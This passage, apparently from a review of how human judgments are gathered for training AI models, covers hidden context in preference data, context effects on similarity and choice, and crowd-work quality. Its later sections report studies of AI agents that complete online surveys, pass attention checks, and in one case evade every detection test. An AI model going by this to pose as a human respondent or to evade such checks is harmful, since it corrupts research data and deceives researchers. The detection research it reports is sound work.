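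Comparisons also lose the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, might slightly annoy 80 richer users (−1 each) and help 20 poorer ones (+10 each). Including it adds 120 in total, but 80% of users prefer a response without it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Random error is less harmful, because if it is independent and follows the same ordinary distribution for every response, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit.

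To detect hidden context, they trained models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They tested these on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop indicated that some context was missing, even though the models had no information about the two sets of instructions. It could not identify the cause, because annotators with different values could produce the same spread.

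### Model the disagreement or repair the question?

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement about harm is information that safety models should learn from rather than average out. They found that personalised models predicted people's ratings better, which would be hard to explain if most ratings were non-attitudes, though some of the gain could come merely from learning that a person rates everything high. Knowing people's demographic and psychological traits helps much less than knowing how they have answered before. Those traits, together with the interactions between them, explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings.

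Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, are closer to Ghafouri and colleagues, who want to establish what the answers measure before anyone models them. Harvey and colleagues argue that even perfect agreement is not evidence of validity, because annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way. From 132 publications and ten interviews, they trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. These causes can look the same in the finished data but require changes to different parts of the annotation process.

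A developer who treats misreadings as values will personalise a chatbot to people's misunderstandings. Treating a difference in values as a misreading may instead lead the developer to tighten the instructions until a minority can no longer express its view. For the helpfulness and harmlessness data, repair is the obvious choice, because recording which instructions each annotator received would supply the missing information. Responses to The Dress need a model of the differences, because people would still see different colours however carefully researchers phrased the question.

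Judgments of harm can fall into either category, so developers need to test which one applies. The table shows the pattern to expect from each source of spread, although real answers will often show a mix of these patterns.

| Source of spread | Same person asked again later | Stated confidence | After clarifying the question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answer changes | Can be high | Spread remains | Average more answers |
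| Uncertainty within a person | Answer changes | Low | Spread remains, unless the question lacked information | Record graded answers |
| Stable differences between people | Answer stays the same | Usually high | Spread remains | Model groups or individuals |
| Different readings | Answer stays the same | Usually high | Spread shrinks | Reword or split the question |

Non-attitudes are hard to distinguish from uncertainty by retesting alone. Offering a "don't know" option helps, and so does checking whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. Researchers can look for different readings of a question by asking a sample of annotators what they took it to mean.

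Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This adds little to the cost; in their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, so each annotator has to judge roughly 190 to 400 items, far more than many online participants do. Even 20 repeats give only a rough measure of one person's consistency. If someone gives the same answer 70% of the time, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, which is too large to justify excluding any but the most erratic annotators. Pooling all 500 repeats reduces the standard error to about 2 points, which is precise enough to compare topics or versions of a question.

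## Experiments on how context changes judgments

A context effect is a change in a person's judgment of an item caused by what surrounds, precedes or frames it. Researchers can test for one by keeping the item the same, changing one part of its context and comparing the answers. Similarity maps assume fixed distances and reward models assume fixed scores, so neither can represent these changes.

### The direction of a comparison

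Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that similarity, unlike distance on a map, often depends on which thing is compared to which. For example, people say that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom that a circle is like an ellipse.

He tested this with 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. First, 69 Israeli students chose between two ways of stating each comparison. All but three preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated how similar one country was to the other, with the order swapped between the groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first (p < 0.01). The paper doesn't give the difference in scale points, so it may have been small.

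In one experiment, 32 people saw two letters flash up one after the other and said whether they were the same. One of the letters was a standard they knew in advance. They mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the standard contained it, as E contains F, but only 12.4% of the time when it contained the standard.

Tversky explained the asymmetry by treating each item as a set of features. The similarity of a to b is θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A), where A and B are their sets of features and f measures how much a set of features stands out. Shared features add to similarity, and features that only one item has subtract from it. People focus on the item they are asked about, so the features only it has count for more (α is larger than β). Suppose f is 5 for the features North Korea and China share, 2 for those only North Korea has, and 6 for those only China has. With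 θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2.

The weights also depend on the question. Tversky asked 30 students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another 30 which was more different. Most students in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, with 67% choosing them as more similar and 70% as more different. Tversky argued that people look more for shared features when judging similarity and more for distinguishing features when judging difference, and that the students knew many of both for the two Germanys. No single set of distances fits both majorities. Roads and Love asked for the most similar images and the THINGS study asked for the odd one out, so the two formats could produce somewhat different maps even for the same pictures.

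### Grouping, and whether a map can allow for it

Similarity judgments can also depend on which other items are shown. Tversky asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that separate those groups. With Poland present, the obvious division is political, and Austria falls on Sweden's side. With Norway in its place, the division becomes geographical, which puts Austria with Hungary. Across 20 such sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

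Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a map can accommodate such shifts if its dimensions stretch and shrink with the context. In a simple version, the distance between items i and j is Σ wₖ|xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|, where xᵢₖ is the position of item i on dimension k and wₖ is the attention given to that dimension. Suppose Austria is 1 unit from Sweden in politics and 3 in location, but 3 units from Hungary in politics and 1 in location. If politics has a weight of 0.7 and location 0.3, Austria is closer to Sweden (1.6) than to Hungary (2.4). Swapping the weights makes Hungary closer without changing any country's position on the map's dimensions.

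In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky built one map of 16 stimuli from the mistakes people made when identifying them. With attention weights added, the map accurately predicted how people classified the same stimuli in four tasks. These weights don't explain the asymmetry in similarity judgments between North Korea and China, because a weighted distance is the same in both directions. Explaining the asymmetry requires another term for how prominent each item is.

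The grouping effect is in some doubt. Someone who thinks Austria resembles the Nordic countries can pick only Sweden from the first set, but either Sweden or Norway from the second. Sweden then loses votes without seeming less similar to Austria. In Tversky's data, the Nordic countries received 49% of the votes in the first set and 40% in the second, so a split vote could account for all but 9 points of Sweden's 35-point fall. With 35 students per group, a 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

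Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this explanation in preregistered replications with Dutch students and online workers in the United States. Participants picked the most similar item and then ranked all three. A ranking shows whether someone places Sweden above Hungary, however many Nordic countries are among the options. Tversky's pattern reappeared in the picks, but the effect was smaller, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43). In the rankings, it shrank to 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25). People still grouped the countries differently when the extra country changed, but the rankings gave no clear evidence that this changed how similar the countries seemed to them.

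Vote splitting is harder to use as an explanation for Tversky's results with drawings of faces. He asked people which of three faces was most like a neutral one. The options always included a frowning face and a smiling face, and the third face either smiled or frowned. The original frowning face received 44% of choices when the extra face smiled and 12% when it frowned. The extra frowning face received only 8%, so vote splitting explains at most 8 of those 32 points. Evers and Lakens found no effect among 254 Dutch students, but a 17.5-point effect remained in the rankings of about 200 online workers. They don't know whether that effect was a false positive or whether some unidentified condition explains the difference.

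Tversky also found a context effect that doesn't involve competing options. Students rated the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland, and gave higher ratings when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. The evidence is thin (p < 0.05), but the effect is directly relevant to similarity ratings, where each participant sees a long list.

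### Choosing, pricing and framing

Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) point out that early research on similarity and on decisions assumed that people convert everything into a common measure, which was psychological distance for similarity and utility for decisions. Experiments in both fields soon produced results that a common measure couldn't describe.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported one of the best-known experiments on how context changes judgments in 1971. They used pairs of gambles with similar average payoffs, one offering a good chance of a modest win and the other a small chance of a large win. For example, one gamble might offer a 95% chance of $4 and the other a 35% chance of $11. Many people choose the safer gamble, yet ask a higher price for the riskier one when told to imagine selling each. A common explanation is that people focus more on the payoffs when setting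 a price, because a price is also an amount of money, and give the probabilities more weight when choosing.

In a preference reversal, someone chooses the safer of two gambles but prices the riskier one higher. Retesting would not detect this, because the person could give the same two answers every time. The same could happen with chatbot responses if people prefer one response in a direct comparison but rate the other higher. Two developers who hired the same annotators but used different formats could then train their models to favor opposite responses.

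Changing the wording of a question can change people's judgments. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described two programmes by the lives each would save, 72% of students preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programmes by deaths, only 22% preferred the certain option, under which 400 people would die. Some of the shift may come from how people read the options, since "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200. If so, clearer wording would reduce the effect.

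Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some of this variation is usable. If an annotator prefers response A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. But the figure depends on which contexts the developer included. If the annotator prefers A whenever the question mentions benefits and B whenever it mentions risks, the 75% is just the share of questions that mentioned benefits.

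### Decoys

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported another kind of context effect in 1982. Suppose cameras A and B each attract half of all buyers. A shop then adds camera C, which is cheaper than B but worse than A in every respect, including price. A's share goes up, even though hardly anyone buys C.

Under the ratio rule behind reward models, adding camera C can't raise A's share. C takes buyers from A and B in proportion to their existing shares, so if A and B start at 50% each and C attracts 2% of buyers, A and B should fall to 49% each. If A rises to 60% instead, no set of scores for the three cameras can fit the choices both with and without C.

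Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) argued that decoys may work only when options are described entirely in numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability rating of 7.2. In their experiments, decoys typically failed when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a quality score. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is plainly worse than another option, which is harder to do with a photograph.

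Both positions suggest that decoys are a greater risk for gambles, which consist of numbers, than for images. Choices13k avoids the classic decoy because each problem has only two options. Chatbot responses have no numerical attributes, but an annotator who sees three or four at once may well notice that one is a poor imitation of another. An easy test for a decoy effect would be to show annotators the same two responses with and without the imitation.

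### Carry-over from the previous trial

The previous item also affects the next answer. Experiments have found that some judgments move towards the previous item and others move away from it.

Suppose an annotator's harmfulness ratings average 50, and each rating shifts by a fifth of the distance between the previous rating and that average. After a prompt rated 90, the next rating is 8 points too high, so a prompt that should get 40 gets 48. If every annotator sees the prompts in the same order, they all make this error, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. If each annotator sees a different random order, the shifts mostly cancel. With ratings that have a standard deviation of 25, the shifts then add a random error of 5 points to each rating, or 1 point to the average of 25 people.

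In papers published in 2010 and 2011, Michael Mozer and colleagues proposed removing the carry-over after the ratings are collected. They model each rating as a mixture of the person's current impression and traces of recent trials, then infer the impressions from the ratings. In the example, this would mean subtracting the 8 points. The correction has to match the person, because subtracting 8 points would double the error for someone whose answers shift 8 points away from the previous item.

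Randomising the order is simpler than correcting for carry-over and needs no theory of how carry-over works, so correction is mainly useful for existing data or for studies that need accurate answers from single individuals. Removing the effect of context makes sense here because nothing corresponds to the previous questionnaire item when the model is in use. When people use the context to judge which features are relevant, a developer may want to model its effect instead.

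### A similarity model with a context image

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, tried to do this with the trials in ImageNet-HSJ, where participants picked the two images most similar to a central one. They treated the central image as the context and grouped the two chosen images with each of the six rejected images in turn, with the rejected image as the odd one out. Each trial therefore produced six triplets. After removing triplets with two images of the same class, they had about 1.26 million.

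In one example, the triplet consists of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores the context picks the dog as the odd one out, presumably because the other two are vehicles. The context is a central image of a deer, and the human answer is the canoe, which leaves two pictures with animals in them. The context-sensitive model also picks the canoe.

The model starts with the embeddings that an existing vision network gives the images. It adjusts them with one fixed transformation and scales them to the same length. For the adjusted embeddings xᵢ and xⱼ, the similarity in context c is

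s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ.

A_c is a matrix computed from the embedding of the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary cosine similarity and the context has no effect. If A_c has different weights along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it strengthens some dimensions and weakens others, much like Nosofsky's attention weights. A full matrix can also re-weight any combination of dimensions. To limit this freedom, Born and colleagues set A_c = B_cᵀB_c, where B_c has only 16 or 32 rows for 768 dimensions, and penalise matrices that are far from the identity. The probability that an image is the odd one out is proportional to exp(s), where s is the similarity between the other two images.

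They tested the model on three networks: ViT (trained on labelled images), SigLIP (images paired with text) and DINOv2 (images alone). Each also had a "human-aligned" version, fine-tuned in earlier work to match human similarity judgments. The table shows the percentage of odd-one-out answers each model predicted correctly. Guessing would give 33%.

| Network | Unchanged | Fixed transformation only | With context |
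|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

The improvement of "up to 15%" in the abstract is relative. For the human-aligned DINOv2, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 68.7%, which is about 9 percentage points, or 15% of 59.8. The relative gains in the table range from 11% to 17%. For the original DINOv2, the paper's appendix implies a gain of 8 points, but the table shows 7. Context helped the human-aligned networks about as much as the others, so matching people's average similarities hadn't made context redundant.

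It is less clear that the model has captured a change in how people compare the three images. Participants were asked to choose the two images most like the deer, rather than the odd one out, so a fixed map could give the same answer by dropping the image farthest from the deer. The formula allows this shortcut. If B_c is a single row equal to the context embedding c, then s = (c·xᵢ)(c·xⱼ), and as long as the dot products are positive, the highest-scoring pair leaves out the image least similar to the context. Born and colleagues don't compare their model with this rule. A direct test would show people the dog, the canoe and the cart both with and without the deer, and ask for the odd one out each time.

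Born and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that two images can each resemble the central one without resembling each other. For example, people can liken the beer bottle to a soda or to cigarettes. If a participant picks the soda and the cigarettes but rejects a matchbox, the conversion records the matchbox as the odd one out, although most people would group it with the cigarettes. Born and colleagues also point out that each trial has only one participant's answer, so their data can't separate a shared effect of context from one person's habits. The model leaves out carry-over and people's goals, and its similarities are symmetric, so it can't reproduce Tversky's asymmetry.

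### Changing the interface

Context effects can make answers unpredictable, but developers can also use them deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the interface to make people's choices fit the learning algorithm's assumptions.

Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Because everyone had learned the same scoring, the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value and could study how they used the scoring to choose between paths.

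Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On path A, it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up six moves away, scoring −1. On path B, it makes three moves straight towards the destination, scoring −3. But if the vehicle then takes the shortest route to the destination, A finishes with 43 points and B with 45. An algorithm based on partial return assumes that people compare only the points earned on the path shown, so they should prefer A. One based on regret assumes that they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible play, so they should prefer B. If the algorithm makes the wrong assumption, it will infer the wrong scoring from sensible choices.

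Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to shift people towards each rule by showing the relevant number beside each path, training them to calculate it, or rewording the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the reworded versions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| Change | People per condition | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
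|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | No clear difference |
| Question reworded | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

Displaying the number worked even though nobody told participants to use it, but it isn't practical because it requires the scoring that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Training is practical, but calculating regret and then learning a second game may have tired participants, who reported more trouble concentrating in that condition. Untrained participants were also fairly close to the regret rule already, which left less room for improvement.

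Rewording a question takes less effort than other changes, but its effects are harder to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. This didn't significantly increase agreement with the rule they had in mind, but it unintentionally brought choices closer to the regret rule.

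The statistical tests compare individual choices. The smaller experiments have about 450 to 500 choices per condition, but these come from only nine or ten people, so one participant who misread the question could affect dozens of choices. The larger experiment with displayed numbers is more convincing.

When people's choices fitted the algorithm's assumptions, the scoring learned from those choices was usually better. The clear exception was training people to use partial return, which made their choices fit that rule but led to worse learned scoring than untrained people's choices did. The difference between these rules hardly matters for most chatbot feedback, because annotators judge a single response rather than a sequence of actions. It could matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

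Training annotators to follow a rule also carries a risk, because it could remove considerations that the rule omits. In the game, the researchers could check the result against the known scoring, but moral and political judgments have no such check. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer instead. A model needs to learn from partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

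### Stating the context

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators what context to assume. Agreement between annotators on which of two responses is better can be as low as 65%, and the paper attributes some of the disagreement to missing information. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

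Suppose a technical answer is 3 units better than a plain one for a doctor and 2 units worse for anyone else. If 20% of the people asking are doctors, the technical answer's average advantage is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. An annotator who imagines a doctor will prefer the technical answer and appear to disagree with the majority, although they may all agree about what each reader needs.

Pitis and colleagues prove that a reward model's error is at most the sum of its error in judging the responses in the true context and its error from guessing the wrong context. Suppose the user is a doctor, and the technical answer's true advantage for doctors is 3. The model would estimate 2.5 if it knew the user was a doctor, but it wrongly assumes otherwise and estimates −2. The total error is 5, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging what doctors need and 4.5 from the wrong guess. In a case like this, asking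 who the user is would help far more than collecting more comparisons.

To test whether models take context into account, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which the better response changes with the context, so a model that ignores the context can only guess. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one context, the better essay is the one that uses verified nutritional and historical facts, and in another it is the one that covers the economic effect on the food industry. The language models of the time made better predictions when given the context, but sometimes failed to take full account of it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on such examples, outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B at using context.

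A language model generated these contexts and preferences, and the researchers designed the examples to be easy to judge. The results therefore show that models can learn to use a stated context, but not how much stating the context would reduce disagreement among people. To measure that, researchers could give two groups of annotators the same pairs of responses, show the context to only one group, and compare how often annotators agree within each group.

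Pitis and colleagues also suggest that stating the context could reduce the amount of data needed, because there may be fewer relevant contexts than possible responses. In their experiments, 16 to 32 expressed preferences were enough to infer a user profile that helped predict many other choices. Specific criteria for a single prompt worked better than a general profile, but someone has to supply them for each prompt.

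### How many questions context adds

A thousand items form 499,500 pairs. If each pair can be shown with any one of the other 998 items as context, there are about 498.5 million possible questions. At 5 seconds per answer and $12 an hour, collecting one answer per pair costs about $8,300, while collecting one for every pair in every context costs about $8.3 million. Born and colleagues' format, in which people compare three images with a fourth as context, allows about 166 billion questions with a thousand images. These totals don't count variations in the direction of the comparison, the previous trial or the wording.

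A researcher who only needs the average similarity of each pair can choose contexts at random instead of testing every one. In the THINGS triplets, for example, a random third item serves as the context for the other two. A similarity map built this way may still be wrong about any particular context.

Predicting judgments in particular contexts is still affordable if context only changes the weights on the dimensions of a shared map. With ten dimensions, each context adds nine unknown numbers, because only the ratios between the weights matter. Finding them takes on the order of 9 × log₂(500 million), or about 260, well-chosen answers, by the same kind of counting as for placing an item on a map. For 1,000 contexts, that is 260,000 answers, plus about 100,000 for the map itself. The total would cost about $6,000, less than asking about every pair once. Like the earlier minimum, this estimate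 assumes that people make no errors and that every question is as informative as possible.

The number falls further if a model can compute the weights from the context item, as Born and colleagues' model does. People then have to judge only enough contexts for the model to learn the rule. It is not yet known whether this works for contexts nobody has judged, because Born and colleagues divided their data by trial, so the same photograph could appear as context in both the training and test data. Holding out every trial that uses certain context images would be a better test.

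Re-weighting the map's dimensions cannot help if the context depends on something the map leaves out. When people think about what to rescue from a burning house, a cat and a photo album become similar because both are irreplaceable. A map based on colour, size and everyday use has no dimension for irreplaceability, so researchers would need to collect new judgments made in that context.

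## Who answers online, and whether the answers are human

Asking the same question in many contexts takes thousands of participants, and researchers usually recruit them through online platforms. Amazon launched one, Mechanical Turk (MTurk), in 2005. A researcher posts a task and a price, workers accept the task from home, and the platform handles payment. In 2008, Rion Snow and colleagues showed that pooled answers from non-experts could match expert labels on several language tasks, and MTurk became a standard source of human judgments. The THINGS triplets and choices13k both came from MTurk. Many academics have since moved to Prolific, a platform built for research.

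### What the platforms select for

In 2026, Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States, 54,000 in the United Kingdom and 13,000 in Canada, according to Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). When they opened a survey to all three countries without quotas, 71% of the 2,500 respondents came from the UK, which has only 32% of those workers. Time of day alone may explain this, since a study that opens in the British morning can fill before most Americans are awake.

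The survey also drew too few people with under 100 approved submissions. Regular participants can be very experienced. The 408 workers who shared their records with Sehgal and colleagues had completed an average of about 1,750 studies in just over three years. Crowd workers also tend to be well educated. In 2016, the Pew Research Center found that 51% of American MTurk workers had a college degree, compared with 36% of employed adults.

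Researchers narrow the pool further. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) accepted only native English speakers living in the UK, the US, Australia or New Zealand who had a 100% approval rating, meaning that no researcher had ever rejected their work. The rating requirement may favour careful workers, but it also makes experienced workers less likely to qualify. Researchers reject about 0.3% of ordinary submissions on Prolific. If rejections were random, a worker would have a 74% chance of a perfect record after 100 studies, but only a 5% chance after 1,000.

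Filters for country and language don't always work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman investigated suspicious MTurk accounts and found that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and were trying to earn money. He also found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook.

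### Do results depend on who answers?

Even simple perceptual judgments can vary between populations. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. When Marshall Segall and colleagues tested people from many societies in the 1960s, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in southern Africa were hardly affected. A model trained on the undergraduates' answers would reproduce an illusion that hardly affects some people.

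Experience with earlier studies can also affect people's answers. In 2015, Jesse Chandler and colleagues had people repeat 12 experimental tasks after a few days, a week or a month. The effects were markedly smaller the second time. Researchers often reuse classic experiments on context and framing, so a worker who has completed 1,750 studies has probably seen some of them before.

Platforms also differ in how carefully people answer. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) compared five sources of participants. Those from Prolific and CloudResearch, another recruitment company, were more likely to follow instructions and give meaningful answers than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of undergraduates. Two platforms can therefore give different results because of who their participants are, how carefully they answer, or both.

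### How often workers use chatbots

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, workers have been able to paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. The THINGS, ImageNet-HSJ, CIFAR-10H and choices13k judgments predate ChatGPT, so this problem doesn't affect them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gave the first estimate, that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated a rate of about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use a model and making copying harder cut the rate by about half.

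Chatbots are especially well suited to summarising, so these figures are weak evidence about other tasks. Sehgal and colleagues measured use across whatever studies workers took. They matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories to their Prolific records and used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had helped with each submission. It classified 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1%) as ChatGPT-assisted, and the rate did not rise detectably between December 2022 and February 2026.

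Yet 68% of these workers had done it at least once, most of them rarely. The 21 heaviest users averaged about 217 assisted submissions each, while the other 387 averaged fewer than seven. Without those 21, the overall rate would have been 0.4%.

Asking workers directly gives a much lower figure for lifetime use. In the survey, 11% said they had ever used AI on a Prolific study. Other respondents took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. One group reported how many of three harmless statements were true of them, and another group did the same for those three plus a statement about using AI on a study. The difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of 14% for AI use. But 63% of respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a study, the figure would be at least 43%. Either the donors are unusual, perhaps because they have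 done so many studies, or many people forget or conceal their AI use even when their answers are hidden.

The 1% figure leaves out other chatbots, which three quarters of the donors also used more than once a month. It also averages over many kinds of study, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates text-heavy tasks as the most exposed. More worrying for alignment, 55% of the assisted submissions used ChatGPT for subjective or personal answers, such as attitudes or preferences, and 53% used it for ratings, choices or other fixed-format answers. Prolific's detector for chatbot text checks only open-ended answers.

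Workers had little reason to stop using AI, because researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. They approved all 60 of the assisted submissions where the instructions visibly banned AI.

### Respondents with no person behind them

An AI agent can also take a whole survey by itself. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of one in the journal *PNAS*. According to Moss, in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, a post on CloudResearch's blog, the agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, the simple questions researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood concludes in the abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

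His test shows what an agent can do once it reaches a survey, but not how many agents there are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent on a managed platform would also have to keep up a credible account over many studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *PNAS* rejected their reply.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, checked seven platforms for AI agents. They first tried 12 detection tests on several commercial agents and on 211 people whom they watched in person. Seven tests were unsuitable because they either caught almost no agents or wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. Every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one of the remaining five, as did 2.4% of the people. On the platforms, the failure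 rate was 6% for Prolific, 9% to 14% for four others, 20% for Qualtrics and 41% for MTurk. The Prolific figure, from 200 respondents, was not significantly higher than the 2.4% for people tested in person. One agent, built with full knowledge of the tests, evaded them every time, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1.

Prolific, itself a platform, funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The study found agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and in 1% or fewer on the other platforms. The flagged MTurk responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help.

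Prolific also built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Zero errors in 124 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Westwood declined to join the study, and points out that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not let them test the tool. CloudResearch sells fraud detection, so its gloomier figures suit its business, as Prolific's do. In a presentation for CloudResearch, DeLuca reported that 18% to 32% of respondents on three unnamed platforms were problematic or fraudulent.

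Independent researchers agree with Prolific about the gap between the two best-known platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both, with the same filters for country and approval rating.

| Study | What it counts | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI | 8% | 84% |
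| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People who failed any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (funded by Prolific) | Responses flagged as automated | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not studied |

The rows count different things, so the fall from 84% to 11% does not mean MTurk improved. Some of the samples are also small, and Xu and Malkin's 8% is four people out of 50. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so anyone extending an older MTurk dataset will probably have to recruit from a different population.

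### What researchers do about it

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Most worked on language technology, more than half were in Europe, and many were PhD students. Researchers who had run into the problem were probably more likely to reply. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

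Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen model-written answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may not have noticed such answers. Forty-one of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. About two thirds of the 31 warned workers not to use AI, 61% used attention checks, a third disabled copying and pasting, and a fifth added tests meant to block bots.

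To spot model-written answers, 28 of the 44 relied on a suspicious style and 28 on unusually fast completion. Speed is a doubtful clue, because suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's surveys took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI reduced the number of suspected users from four in 50 to none, but this could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced estimated use to at least about 28%, but 29% of responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

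The survey describes the problems that suspect answers cause but does not quantify them. Researchers spend time inspecting answers, lose valid data when they guess wrong, and may punish honest workers. More than half of the 44 researchers surveyed had excluded suspect answers and 39% had refused to approve them, though only five had used an automated detector. Six had left suspect answers in the data without marking them.

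### Scoring workers without an answer key

When workers answer by clicking, there is no writing style to help show whether the answer came from a person or a model. For such tasks, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers match those of others. Agreement alone is a poor score, because if 95% of comments are harmless, a worker who always clicks "harmless" agrees with almost everyone. Peer prediction therefore subtracts the agreement between two workers' answers to different questions. A worker who always clicks "harmless" agrees with others as often on different questions as on the same one, and so scores zero.

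Workers who copy the same chatbot also agree with one another, and their agreement does depend on the question. To remove it, the researcher gets a language model to answer the questions too, and compares only questions on which it gave the same answer, z. For questions with two options, a worker's score is

Σ P(z) × [P(agree on the same question | z) − P(agree on different questions | z)],

where the sum runs over the model's possible answers.

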